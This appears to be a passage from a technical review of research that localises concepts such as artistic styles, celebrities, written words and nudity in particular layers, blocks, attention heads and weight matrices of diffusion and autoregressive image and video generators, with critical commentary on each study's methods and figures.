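Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, 33 from each model except DeepFloyd. Each pair had a normal picture and one made with the prompt swapped in the chosen window. The paper reports that the evaluators confirmed the effect in 92.58% of cases, meaning they gave a rating above 1 on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change). The top rating made up 59% of ratings for facts, 39% for objects and 14% for style. More than a third of the style ratings were 1 or 2, so the swap often weakened Van Gogh's style without removing it. The evaluators saw altered pictures only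 from the chosen windows, so the claim that other windows have less effect depends on the CLIP scores.

The same layers control concepts in OpenJourney and its parent model. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the locations depend more on the architecture than on the training data. But OpenJourney started from its parent's trained weights, so it could have inherited the locations. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a better test because it has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder, and it was trained separately. Its window of layers for objects starts two layers later, which suggests that architecture alone doesn't determine the location.

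In DeepFloyd, the windows differed even between prompts of the same kind. Van Gogh's style depended on layers from 12 onwards and Monet's on layers from 16. The British monarch's identity depended on layers from 6 and the US president's on layers from 12. Averaging over many prompts would obscure such differences, and may hide smaller ones in the other models.

*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) examines which layers control written words in a picture, such as the word on a sign. The researchers swapped the prompt in one cross-attention layer at a time and used text-recognition software to read the words in the resulting images. In DeepFloyd, a single layer, 17, had a strong effect across the test prompts. In SDXL, the layers that controlled written words were 55 to 57, far from the ranges of layers that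 control style and objects.

Other work on SDXL also separates attributes by location, but at the level of whole U-Net blocks. In *Abstract-LoRA*, Hu (2026) changed "a woman" to "a man" in the prompt for one block, which changed the person but not the background. Changing "plain background" to "complex background" in another block changed the background but not the person. An earlier method, B-LoRA, had linked a third block to style.

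### Direct and indirect effects

In their causal tracing study, Basu and colleagues concluded that the cross-attention layers were mostly unimportant. A year later, LocoGen found that a few of them control a concept. The results are compatible because the experiments measure different things.

Causal tracing measures an indirect effect, the part of the prompt's influence that passes through one chosen activation. Basu and colleagues describe LocoGen as measuring a direct effect, because it changes what a layer receives from the prompt. Only that first connection is direct, since the altered layer's output still passes through all the later layers and denoising steps before it affects the picture.

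Restoring one cross-attention layer usually fails to bring the style back, so a single layer is usually not sufficient to produce it. When LocoGen withholds the name "Van Gogh" from a window of two layers, the style fades even though the other fourteen still receive the name, so the window is necessary for the full style. Both tests are needed because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other.

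Causal tracing also favors other kinds of layers over cross-attention layers. Restoring a residual block can bring back what several earlier cross-attention layers supplied, while restoring a cross-attention layer's output brings back only what that layer adds.

LocoGen replaces the artist's name with a sensible phrase instead of noise, so the window pushes the picture towards an ordinary painting. Some of the effect may therefore come from the new phrase rather than from the loss of the name.

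The choice of phrase also limits what LocoGen can find. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that experiments of this kind detect only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. "In the style of Van Gogh" and "in the style of a painting" both describe a painting, so LocoGen would miss layers that make the picture look painted regardless of the artist.

### Routing and storage

The key and value matrices of the two-layer style window in Stable Diffusion 1.5 contain about 3.9 million parameters, less than half a percent of the U-Net. These matrices control artistic styles, but the styles may not be stored in them. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that they are, describing styles and facts as "concentrated" in a small subset of the cross-attention layers. Basu and colleagues describe such layers sometimes as controlling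 a concept and sometimes as storing knowledge about it.

LocoGen changes which words reach which cross-attention layers and leaves the weights unchanged. The experiment therefore shows where the U-Net takes in the information that the picture should look like a Van Gogh. This is evidence about routing, the path by which a concept's name influences the image, but it doesn't identify the weights that store what the concept looks like.

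At least two arrangements would produce the same LocoGen result. In one, the value matrices at layers 8 and 9 turn the painter's name into a detailed description of swirls and thick strokes, so they store much of the style. In the other, they pass on a short signal that identifies the painter, and later convolutions, self-attention layers and MLPs supply the strokes. In both cases, giving those two layers "a painting" instead removes the style, because the swap cuts off the information about the painter before the network produces any strokes.

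In the experiments on facts, the model generates an image of Biden when layer 6 and its neighbour receive "Joe Biden" and the other layers receive "President of the United States". But because the researchers supplied the name, the result does not show that these layers store the link between the office and the man. Basu and colleagues had earlier updated the same fact by editing the text encoder. Changes in either place would be expected to affect the image if both lie on the path from the prompt to the image.

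Written words are perhaps the clearest example of routing. Staniszewski and colleagues gave the localised layers a prompt that differed from the main one in both the word and the scene, for instance a book cover with "Love" instead of a sign with "STOP". The picture tended to take its word from the new prompt and its scene from the old one. In SDXL, the score for how well the written text matched the new word rose from 0.21 to 0.33, while the picture's similarity to the original scene fell only from 0.73 to 0.72. The layers therefore pass on the word from their prompt, and the rest of that prompt has little effect on the picture. The test words were ordinary words from Wikipedia, so the layers seem more likely to pass on spelling than to hold a picture of each word.

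None of this rules out storage in cross-attention. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) suggests that keys and queries determine where a word acts in the picture, while values affect the shape and appearance of what the word depicts. If so, the value matrices may well hold some visual content. LocoGen changes the input to keys and values together, so it does not show how much each contributes. Testing storage requires changing the network itself, which Basu and colleagues later did by rewriting the matrices at these locations with a method called LocoEdit and by switching off individual neurons there. Later sections cover both experiments.

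### Attention heads that match human concepts

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, eight in each layer, and different heads may respond to different parts of a prompt. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly each head responds to 34 kinds of concept, including colours, animals, materials and image styles.

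For each of 34 concepts, they had a language model choose ten words, such as "wood" and "glass" for materials. They generated 2,100 varied pictures. At each of the 50 denoising steps, they picked one random word per concept, computed each head's keys for those words, and compared the keys with the head's queries from the unfinished picture. The concept with the most attention, averaged over all positions, received one vote for that head. Counting votes instead of adding attention values keeps heads with large values from dominating the result.

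Each concept ends up with 128 totals across all the pictures, one per head. Park and colleagues scale these totals and call the result a head relevance vector. The patterns changed little from one denoising step to the next.

Attention readouts are weak evidence, so they also tested the vectors by intervening. They multiplied the attention that a head gave to the prompt's words by −2, altering more and more heads in order of relevance. In a picture of a copper object, the copper look disappeared after they altered the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, it lasted until they had altered 71.

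The area between the CLIP score curves for the two orders of heads averaged 10.1 over six concepts, compared with 0.6 for random orders. The gap was less clear for materials, where the area was 6.6 and one of the three random orders reached 5.9.

The factor of −2 is a severe intervention because it reverses and doubles a head's contribution instead of just removing it. The results also show only loose specialisation. In SDXL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared only after the researchers altered the 211 heads most relevant to furniture. The categories are also broad, so a vector for "animals" does not identify heads for cats, nor does one for "image style" identify heads for Van Gogh.

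Head relevance vectors are better evidence about routing than about storage, because Park and colleagues compute the votes only from queries and keys, without the value matrices that supply the content. A head with a high score for materials responds to words for materials, but it may hold no information about how copper looks.

The vectors can also change which meaning of a word the model draws. Stable Diffusion often draws the plant when "lavender" in the prompt refers to a colour. Park and colleagues strengthened attention to that word in heads relevant to colour and weakened it in heads relevant to plants. Over ten ambiguous prompts with ten pictures each, the share of pictures that people judged to show the wrong meaning fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. The text encoder's output and the weights were the same in both conditions, so the encoded word must have contained enough information for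 either meaning, and the balance between heads influenced which one the model drew.

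## Which blocks carry a concept in diffusion transformers and autoregressive models

LocoGen needs a new set of images for every window of layers it tests, and it can't find groups of layers that are far apart. Both limits matter more in a diffusion transformer, which may have dozens of blocks. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much the words for a concept add to the image in each block, ranked the blocks, and withheld those words from the highest-ranked ones. Changing the prompt in two to four blocks removed some concepts, but others required changing it in almost half the network.

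### Measuring what a word adds to the picture

The measurement is called attention contribution. For image position i and prompt token j in a given block, it is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\; v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{O} \Big\|_2$$

Here attn is the share of attention that the position gives the token in head h, v is the token's value vector in that head, and W_O is the head's part of the output matrix. Their product is the vector that the token contributes to the image through that head. The formula sums these vectors over all H heads and takes the length of the result.

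An attention map shows only the share of attention each image patch gives to each token. Suppose a patch of sky gives "Gogh" a share of 0.4 in two blocks, but the transformed value vector is ten times longer in the second. The maps show the same value for that patch, but the contribution is ten times larger in the second block. Attention contribution is therefore a better readout, but a long vector may still have little effect if later blocks don't use it. The formula also doesn't compare the vector with the image activation to which the block adds it, so equal scores could mean a large change in one block and a small one in another.

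To rank the blocks for Batman, Zarei and colleagues generated pictures from prompts that name him, such as "the Batman walking through a desert". They scored each block by averaging the contribution of his name over all image positions, prompts and random seeds. They then generated pictures again, but gave the K highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt, "a character walking through a desert". In PixArt-α, this only requires swapping the input to cross-attention. In FLUX, the text vectors change from block to block, so the researchers ran the model once with each prompt and replaced the text vectors entering the chosen blocks in the Batman run with those from the neutral run.

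In FLUX, the prompt may also reach the blocks by a route that the swap doesn't change. *SHIFT* (2026) describes how FLUX.1 also receives a single vector from a CLIP encoder that summarises the whole prompt. The model combines this vector with the denoising step and uses the result to set scaling and gating factors inside the blocks. Zarei and colleagues describe overwriting only the text branch. If the summary vector still came from the Batman prompt, every block received some information about the name, and the concept could look more widely spread than it is.

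### Six kinds of concept in three models

Zarei and colleagues built a set of test concepts called LOCK, short for "localization of knowledge".

| Category | Concepts | Example | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 1,108 | Claude Monet | a painting |
| Sensitive content | 50 | a dead body covered in blood | a person |
| Animals | 40 | a giraffe | an animal |
| Copyrighted characters | 31 | Harry Potter | a character |
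| Celebrities | 30 | Albert Einstein | a person |
| Landmarks | 20 | the Eiffel Tower | a place |

For each artist, they used 20 prompts to rank the blocks and 30 others to test the ranking. They used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether the concept was visible in each picture. They considered LLaVA and the CLIP score less reliable for styles, so there they used CSD, a similarity measure designed for artistic styles.

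The three models were PixArt-α with 28 blocks, FLUX with 57 and SANA with 10, by the researchers' count. They took the top 40% of blocks for each concept and counted how often each block appeared. In SANA, the same small group of blocks appeared repeatedly. In PixArt-α, the selection was more spread out, although some blocks were consistently prominent. The comparison is rough because the top 40% means four blocks in SANA and about eleven in PixArt-α.

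Results varied more by category in FLUX. When the same number of blocks received the neutral prompt, LLaVA's scores fell much further for characters, landmarks and celebrities than for animals. For characters, changing the prompt in just two of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score. Zarei and colleagues conclude that FLUX encodes animals more diffusely. Part of the difference may come from how narrowly each concept is defined. A small change to a face can make Einstein unrecognisable, whereas a giraffe with different markings and proportions is still a giraffe. A test of whether the concept is still present would then make celebrities look more localised than animals even if both used the same number of blocks.

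The number of blocks that had to be changed to remove a style varied widely within one model. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles. Picasso's typically needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve, or 43% of the network. The styles of Patrick Caulfield, who painted flat areas of colour with black outlines, and James Turrell, who works with light, disappeared after very few. Zarei and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o lists of artists grouped by the number of blocks, and its output linked abstract and simple styles to fewer blocks than detailed and textured ones. The pattern is plausible, but GPT-4o's output was based on the artists' reputations, and it might have produced some pattern for any grouping. Counting edges or textures in the generated pictures would be a stronger test.

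### What "localised" means for a style

An exhaustive search over windows gives less dramatic results. Zarei and colleagues tried all 28 windows of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first. With the normal prompt, the average style score was 0.848. The best window lowered it to 0.767, and the six blocks with the highest attention contribution lowered it to 0.778. The CLIP score fell from 0.226 to 0.202 and 0.206, respectively.

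Zarei and colleagues regard the two results as comparable and point out that their method was about 28 times faster. But the ranking could have produced any of 376,740 sets of six blocks, yet a window of adjacent blocks still had a slightly larger effect. Evidently, withholding a name does not always have the most effect in the blocks where the name adds the longest vectors.

A drop of 0.07 or 0.08 with six blocks also seems hard to reconcile with losing four fifths of the styles after four. The share of styles counted as lost depends heavily on the threshold. Zarei and colleagues count a style as removed when its CSD distance from pictures made without the style exceeds 0.82, a level they equate with leaving the artist out of the prompt. This criterion can't be right as written, because a picture that loses the style should move closer to pictures made without it.

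The 0.82 threshold may be a maximum for similarity to the artist's style. If so, the average scores with the artist named everywhere and with the artist not named at all differ by only about 0.03, and the score hardly separates a Van Gogh from an ordinary painting. Or the threshold may be a minimum for similarity to the pictures without the style. Then the averages of 0.848 and 0.77 come from a different comparison, and it isn't clear how low the score would go if the style were completely absent.

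A style is therefore "localised in four blocks" if its score crosses a chosen threshold when four blocks no longer receive the artist's name. A different threshold or neutral phrase could give a different number of blocks. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine how many blocks a concept needs without an outside measure such as CSD, and that there is no benchmark with known answers. They also used the ranking to choose which blocks to retrain. Retraining tests the weights more directly, and later sections cover it.

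### Attention heads in FLUX

FLUX.1-dev has 1,368 attention heads, 24 in each block. *What Concepts Lie Within?* measures each head's sensitivity to a concept by the attention that image positions give to the concept's word. It averages over only the 5% of positions that attend to the word most, because an object usually fills a small part of the picture. Zarei and colleagues compute attention contribution by averaging over every position, so a small object affects the result less.

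The researchers wrote 15 prompts for each of 100 kinds of object. The most sensitive 5% of heads (about 68) accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity. For nudity, the only concept they mapped block by block, these heads were mostly in blocks 6 to 27.

They then set the attention to the word "nude" to zero in some of the heads. In the example they show, this removed the nudity when applied to the most sensitive 5% of heads, but not when applied to the least sensitive 99%. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt also described nudity in other words, which the researchers left in place. Still, the first result shows that a small share of the heads was necessary in this case.

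The pattern of sensitivity across all 1,368 heads also identified the concept. For 98.7% of prompts, the most similar pattern among the other prompts came from one with the same object. FLUX may handle each kind of object through its own combination of heads. The result could also come from the text encoding, because each word has its own encoded vector, and different vectors would produce different attention patterns even if the heads had no specialised role in drawing the objects.

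### Blocks that every picture needs

A block can be important for a picture without responding strongly to any particular word. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, looked for such blocks in FLUX by removing them one at a time. They generated pictures from 64 varied prompts, then repeated this for each block with the activations bypassing it unchanged. They define the vitality of block ℓ as

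$$\text{vitality}(\ell) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s,p} d\big(M_{\text{full}}(s,p),\, M_{-\ell}(s,p)\big)$$

where k is the number of pictures, M_full(s,p) is the picture from the complete model with seed s and prompt p, M_−ℓ(s,p) is the picture without the block, and d is their similarity according to the image network DINOv2. A block is vital if removing it changes the pictures a lot.

In the supplement to the published version, Avrahami and colleagues (2025) list ten vital blocks in FLUX.1-dev, counting from zero: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. Eight of the ten stayed on the list with all four similarity measures they used. Blocks 25 and 28 dropped out when they used CLIP or LPIPS instead of DINO.

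With block 0 removed, the model produced only noise. Removing block 18 changed the overall structure and the subject's identity, while removing block 56 changed texture and fine detail. Removing block 5 or 52 made little difference. Because each block adds to a running sum, the others can often make up for a missing one.

Bypassing a block is a harsher test than withholding a name from it, because bypassing removes the block's attention and MLP weights together, and with them everything the block does to the image. The test also can't isolate any one concept, since block 0 is needed for Van Gogh but equally for a photograph of a bus.

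The vital blocks 53, 54 and 56 come well after the range where *What Concepts Lie Within?* finds most of the heads sensitive to nudity, and removing block 56 changes texture. If other concepts follow the same pattern, a concept's name has its main effect in the first half of FLUX, while some blocks near the end shape surfaces and details and depend less directly on the name. None of these studies ran both tests on the same concept, so this is a guess.

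In one example, Avrahami and colleagues also edited a picture of a man so that he would hold an avocado. The part of the image due to change attended strongly to the word "avocado" in the vital blocks, but mostly to the image in the other blocks. Some vital blocks may therefore be where FLUX balances the prompt against the image generated so far.

### Scale and position in autoregressive models

Next-scale autoregressive models such as Infinity add another complication, because the same block runs once for each resolution. At scale s, the model predicts a whole grid of tokens r_s at once, given the prompt and all the coarser grids. The unfinished picture is the sum of everything so far:

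$$f_s = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \text{upsample}\big(\text{lookup}(r_i)\big)$$

The lookup turns tokens into vectors, and upsampling stretches a coarse grid to the current size. A name could matter in block 10 at the coarsest scale but not at the finest.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, introduced a method called LoCo that scores every combination of layer, scale and image position. Their score resembles attention contribution:

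$$\text{Score}_{\ell,s,p} = \Big\|\Big[\sum_{j \in I} \text{attn}^{1}_{p,j} v^{1}_{j}\,;\;\dots\;;\sum_{j \in I} \text{attn}^{H}_{p,j} v^{H}_{j}\Big]\Big\|_2$$

Here I is the set of tokens that name the concept, and the semicolons show that the heads' vectors are concatenated. The formula leaves out the output matrix W_O, so it measures what the heads collect from the concept's name before W_O determines what reaches the image. Jiang and colleagues averaged the scores over many prompts, selected the top 5% of combinations, and gave only those a neutral prompt.

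Their test set, LoCoBench, has 1,467 concepts in ten categories and about 66,000 prompts. It largely overlaps with LOCK but adds brands, weapons, substances and general styles such as origami. To check that the scores identify the right places, Jiang and colleagues also changed the prompt in the lowest-scoring 5% and in a random 5%. The CLIP scores for Infinity, averaged over 500 prompts, were as follows:

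| Where the prompt was neutral | Match with the concept | Match with the background |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The high-scoring places clearly have the largest effect on the concept. An exhaustive search over combinations of layer and scale did only slightly better, at 0.182. The random row is hard to explain, because using the neutral prompt in random places damaged the background more than using it in the high-scoring places, even though that prompt describes the same background as the original.

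Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that these places also serve other concepts. They located nudity in Infinity-8B and applied the neutral text there while generating pictures from a standard set of 4,703 prompts. Detections of nudity fell from 211 to 55. But the same intervention also worsened pictures unrelated to nudity. On captions of everyday photographs, the FID, a distance between sets of generated and real pictures where lower is better, rose from 29.3 to 52.4.

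For Van Gogh, Batman, nudity and the Eiffel Tower, the top 5% changed little with the random seed or the prompt. Two sets for the same concept shared about 90% of their combined members across seeds and 84% across prompts. Sets for different concepts shared 4.4%, not far above the 2.6% expected for two random sets of this size. These four concepts have little in common, though, and Jiang and colleagues expect closely related concepts to overlap more. Comparing cats with dogs, or Van Gogh with Gauguin, would better show how finely the model separates related concepts.

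Jiang and colleagues attribute 94.7% of the signal to the first two of ten scales. They presumably mean its strength, because the first two grids have so few positions that they could hardly make up most of the top 5% by number. An early peak makes sense in this kind of model because the finer grids can only refine Batman if the coarsest ones already contain some trace of him.

But Jiang and colleagues explain that the later scales add the facial details and other cues that make a concept recognisable. During the first scales, the prompt seems to determine that Batman will appear, and much of his appearance emerges afterwards. A scale is a stage in the computation rather than a location in the checkpoint, because the model uses the same weights at every scale. It also uses the same weights at every position in the image, so the layer is the only one of LoCo's three coordinates that identifies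 particular weights.

### The case of HunyuanImage 3.0

Jiang and colleagues report similar results for HunyuanImage 3.0, which they describe as another next-scale model. But Tencent, which developed the model, writes in the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) that it predicts text one token at a time and produces images by diffusion. It is built on a language model with over 80 billion parameters. Image tokens can attend to all the preceding text and to every other token of the same image. Tencent's description of the architecture does not include a sequence of growing grids.

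It is therefore unclear what a scale means in the LoCo results for HunyuanImage 3.0. The denoising steps might have served as scales, but they all work at one resolution. The formula also assumes a separate cross-attention in which to swap the text, and the model has none. The CLIP scores fell by about as much as Infinity's, which may still show that the intervention suppressed concepts, but they can't confirm that concepts enter at coarse scales in a second family of image models. The results for Infinity and its video counterpart, InfinityStar, are better evidence that concepts enter at those scales.

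Mapping concepts by layer is also harder in HunyuanImage 3.0 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer has one MLP that all tokens share and 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, and each token uses eight of the experts. Two concepts could therefore depend on the same layer but use largely different weights there.

### Concept depth in video models

Many text-to-video models are also diffusion transformers. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found that the best depth for removing a concept from these models depends on the concept. The paper's method, CLEAR, trains a small network to rewrite a layer's activations as a set of features, most of them inactive at any moment, and then subtracts the features specific to the concept. In the same training run, CLEAR learns which layer most clearly separates prompts with the concept from similar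 prompts without it.

They compared the learned choice with a manual search on Wan2.2-5B, a video model with five billion parameters. The percentages are the share of video frames that still showed the concept.

| Concept | Manual choice | Frames with the concept | Learned choice | Frames with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer dog | layer 12 | 0.0% | layer 2 | 4.8% |
| Parachute | layer 8 | 15.8% | layer 6 | 18.4% |
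| Nudity | layer 16 | 4.2% | layer 18 | 10.9% |

The layers in this experiment belong to the T5 text encoder, not to the network that generates the video. The result shows that word meanings become separable at different depths of a language model. It doesn't show where the appearance of a parachute is stored, because T5 wasn't trained on images.

Even within the encoder, there may be no single right depth. Without any intervention, the springer dog appeared in 23.6% of frames. Intervening at layer 12 removed it completely, but intervening at layer 2 still cut its appearances by about four fifths. For nudity, intervening at most of the early and middle layers that Xie and colleagues tested suppressed the concept strongly, but the videos then matched the rest of the prompt much less well. A layer can therefore seem to store a concept only because disturbing it harms everything in the output.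 The figures are also somewhat unstable. For layer 18, the paper gives 10.9% in one comparison and 32.9% in another.

### Whether one map fits several architectures

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) summarizes earlier work on U-Nets as showing that cross-attention carries meaning from the prompt, while spatial layout depends mainly on self-attention. It adds that researchers have observed similar patterns in transformers. This division could apply fairly directly to PixArt-α, which has separate cross-attention and self-attention layers. FLUX uses a single kind of attention layer for both jobs, so any division would have to be between heads or between blocks.

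No list of block numbers carries over from one model to another. PixArt-α and SANA both take in the prompt through cross-attention, yet Zarei and colleagues found concepts spread out across the blocks in one and concentrated in the other. The two models also have different text encoders, so the denoiser's design may not be the reason for the difference. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use the same basic kind of block, but of the blocks Avrahami and colleagues found vital in Stable Diffusion 3 (0, 7, 8 and 9), only block 0 is also on their list for FLUX.

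U-Nets are easier to compare because "the coarse layers" means much the same thing in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The blocks of a diffusion transformer all work on a grid of the same size, and the design doesn't assign structure to block 18 or texture to block 56, so training must have produced that arrangement. Training the same transformer twice from different random starting weights and running the same tests on both copies would show how much of the arrangement is accidental.

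## Attention weights and MLP weights: which hold appearance

Every block of a diffusion transformer contains attention layers and an MLP, so a ranking of blocks doesn't show which weights inside them hold what Batman looks like. In experiments on face generators, the appearance of the faces depended mostly on the MLPs and two of the four matrices in each attention layer, and much less on the other two matrices. Many researchers expect the MLP, rather than attention, to hold appearance, because MLPs in language models work somewhat like memories.

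### An MLP as a key-value memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested the idea on a language model. Leaving out bias terms, they write an MLP as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here x is the activation vector at one position and m is the number of hidden units. Each unit has a key k_i, from the MLP's first matrix, and a value v_i, from the second. The function f can be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit compares x with its key and adds its value to the output in proportion to the match. Attention also uses keys and values, but it computes them from each new prompt or image. In an MLP they are weights, so training can store lasting content in them.

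Suppose that a patch's activation has just three numbers, for sky, paint and swirls, and that the MLP has two hidden units:

$$k_1 = (1, 1, 0),\; v_1 = (0, 0, 0.5) \qquad k_2 = (1, -1, 0),\; v_2 = (0, 0, -0.5)$$

The first unit responds to painted sky and adds swirls, and the second responds to photographed sky and removes them. A painted patch might enter as x = (2, 3, 0). Its match with the first key is 2 + 3 = 5, and its match with the second is 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The MLP therefore adds 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the swirl number. A photographed patch, x = (2, −1, 0), matches both keys, with scores of 1 and 3, so the MLP changes the swirl number by 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. In a real network, single numbers seldom have such clear meanings.

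Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model with 4,096 hidden units per layer. They sampled 160 keys and retrieved the 25 training passages that matched each key best. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every key's passages. One key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

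To test the values, the researchers converted each one into a ranking of possible next words. For up to 3.5% of the values in the upper layers, the top-ranked word was the one that followed the best-matching passage for the value's key, compared with about 0.0004% expected by chance.

Even in this model, a single unit rarely determined the result, so the units are better described as contributing to an answer than as storing one. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its units.

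Researchers can't simply repeat the test of the values on an image generator, because it has no list of output words to rank. They can measure which patches activate a unit, but it is harder to find out what the unit's value adds to the picture. The MLPs may also have a smaller share of the weights. They have two thirds in the usual language-model design but, by the same arithmetic, half in a diffusion transformer block with both self-attention and cross-attention at the same width.

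### Gathering context and predicting patches

Kang and colleagues offer an account of how attention and MLPs divide the work of removing noise. To clean up a noisy patch, a network can use other patches of the same picture, such as one eye as a guide to the other. Their account splits this into an aggregator, which collects information from relevant patches, and a predictor, which turns that information into a clean patch. In a simplified network with one layer, attention is the aggregator and the MLP is the predictor:

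$$\hat{x}_m = \text{MLP}\Big(\sum_{l}\sum_{h} A^{h}_{m,l}\; W^{h}_O W^{h}_V\, \varphi_l\Big)$$

Here φ_l is the activation of patch l, and A is the share of attention that patch m gives to patch l in head h. As in cross-attention, the query and key matrices, which appear only in A, determine where the layer attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. The MLP then applies its own keys and values to the sum.

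The roles can mix in a real model because it has many layers. If training changes the value matrices in one block, the next block receives different activations and computes different queries from them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that every layer does these two jobs.

Patches can be denoised quite well from limited context. JiT-L, a 459-million-parameter model trained on ImageNet, divides a picture into 256 patches. At a moderate noise level, its squared error was 0.0151 with all the patches and 0.0161 with only the nearest 32. The gap was larger at four times that noise level, where the error was 0.0436 with all the patches and 0.0532 with the nearest 32.

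The choice of context also carried over between models. Kang and colleagues used the attention of a smaller model, JiT-B, to select patches for JiT-L. When little noise remained, these patches worked better than those chosen by distance or other fixed rules. With heavy noise, choosing the nearest patches worked about as well or better. Which patches are useful thus seems to depend partly on the kind of picture, and two models with different weights can attend to similar patches.

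### Moving weights between face models

Kang and colleagues tested which weights hold appearance by fine-tuning three face generators and copying some of the fine-tuned weights back into the originals. The generators, which take no prompt, make pictures 64, 128 and 256 pixels wide and have 44, 134 and 457 million parameters. The fine-tuning datasets were AAHQ (stylised portraits), AFHQ-v2 (animal faces) and FFHQ (photographs of people).

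Fine-tuning changed the query-key matrices, the value-output matrices and the MLPs together, with about the same number of trainable parameters in each group. The researchers then copied the changes from only one or two groups into the original model. They generated pictures from the same noise with this transplanted model, the original and the fully fine-tuned model, and used the image network DINO to measure how far the transplanted model's pictures were from those of the other two.

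Pictures made with the new query-key matrices stayed closer to the original model's in all nine combinations of generator and dataset. Pictures made with the new value-output matrices and MLPs were closer to the fine-tuned model's and took on animal features or a drawn look.

The MLPs did not achieve this alone. Transplanting only the MLPs brought the pictures closer to the fine-tuned model in just one of the six combinations with stylised portraits or animals. The value-output matrices must therefore contribute, but Kang and colleagues did not transplant them without the MLPs, so these matrices may hold most of the new look, or the look may appear only when both groups change.

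Part of the contrast also comes from the size of the changes. The combined change to the value-output matrices and MLPs was 1.55 to 2.22 times as large as the change to the query-key matrices. When Kang and colleagues scaled the combined change down to the same size, the pictures were closer to the fine-tuned model's in only two of the nine combinations. In all nine, they were still closer to the fine-tuned model's pictures than the pictures from the query-key transplants were, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

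A picture can resemble the fine-tuned model's output without being a good portrait. The value-output and MLP transplant had a better (lower) FID against real pictures from the new dataset than the query-key transplant in only four of the nine combinations. For stylised portraits, its FID was much better in the largest generator (36.9 against 65.9) but worse in the middle one (58.1 against 49.6). The weights had adapted to each other during fine-tuning, and separating them can damage the pictures for reasons largely unrelated to where a style is stored.

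### Training one group at a time

Fine-tuning each group separately avoids mismatched parts. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the same three generators on 1,057 of the 1,336 artistic portraits in MetFaces. In each run they trained small low-rank updates to some of the weights and froze the rest. Every run had the same number of trainable parameters except the last, which trained the whole denoiser. The table gives the average FID over three runs.

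| Weights trained | 64-pixel model | 128-pixel model | 256-pixel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 58.67 | 81.98 | 80.18 |
| Value-output | 54.91 | 74.72 | 76.77 |
| MLP | 54.47 | 73.64 | 75.45 |
| Value-output and MLP | 54.36 | 73.99 | 75.20 |
| All three groups | 54.50 | 73.94 | 75.41 |
| Whole denoiser | 66.37 | 84.30 | 103.68 |

Training only the query-key matrices gave clearly worse results than any other small update. The new style could be stored almost equally well in the value-output matrices or the MLPs. By a second measure, KID, training only the value-output matrices even gave slightly better results in the two smaller models. These scores don't support the idea that attention handles layout and the MLP holds appearance. The clearer division is within the attention layer, between the query-key matrices, which select patches, and the value-output matrices, which pass on their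 content.

Training the whole denoiser scored worst, as the last row of the table shows, even though it can make any change the smaller updates can. The likely reason is overfitting to so few portraits, though Kang and colleagues used the same training settings throughout and suggest that others might have helped. The scores therefore measure how well a group of weights learns from about a thousand pictures. This limits the method, because a group could score badly and still hold much of the original model's information about faces.

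### One memory for every layer

If MLPs are memories, each layer might need its own. Kang and colleagues tested this by training pairs of 12-layer models from scratch, both of the same size, about 134 million parameters. One model in each pair had ordinary MLPs, while in the other all the layers shared a single bank of 2,304 keys and values.

| Training data | FID with separate MLPs | FID with a shared bank |
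|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, 128 pixels | 14.51 | 11.13 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 64.75 | 56.93 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | 78.34 | 75.50 |

The shared bank did better in all three pairs, although each model was trained only once. It may still make sense to ask which layer holds an appearance, because although every layer uses the same entries, each has its own matrices for translating them before use. By the paper's formulas, the bank has about 8.5 million parameters and these matrices have about 48 million. About 85% of the weights that replaced the MLPs are therefore specific to one layer and could hold much of the content.

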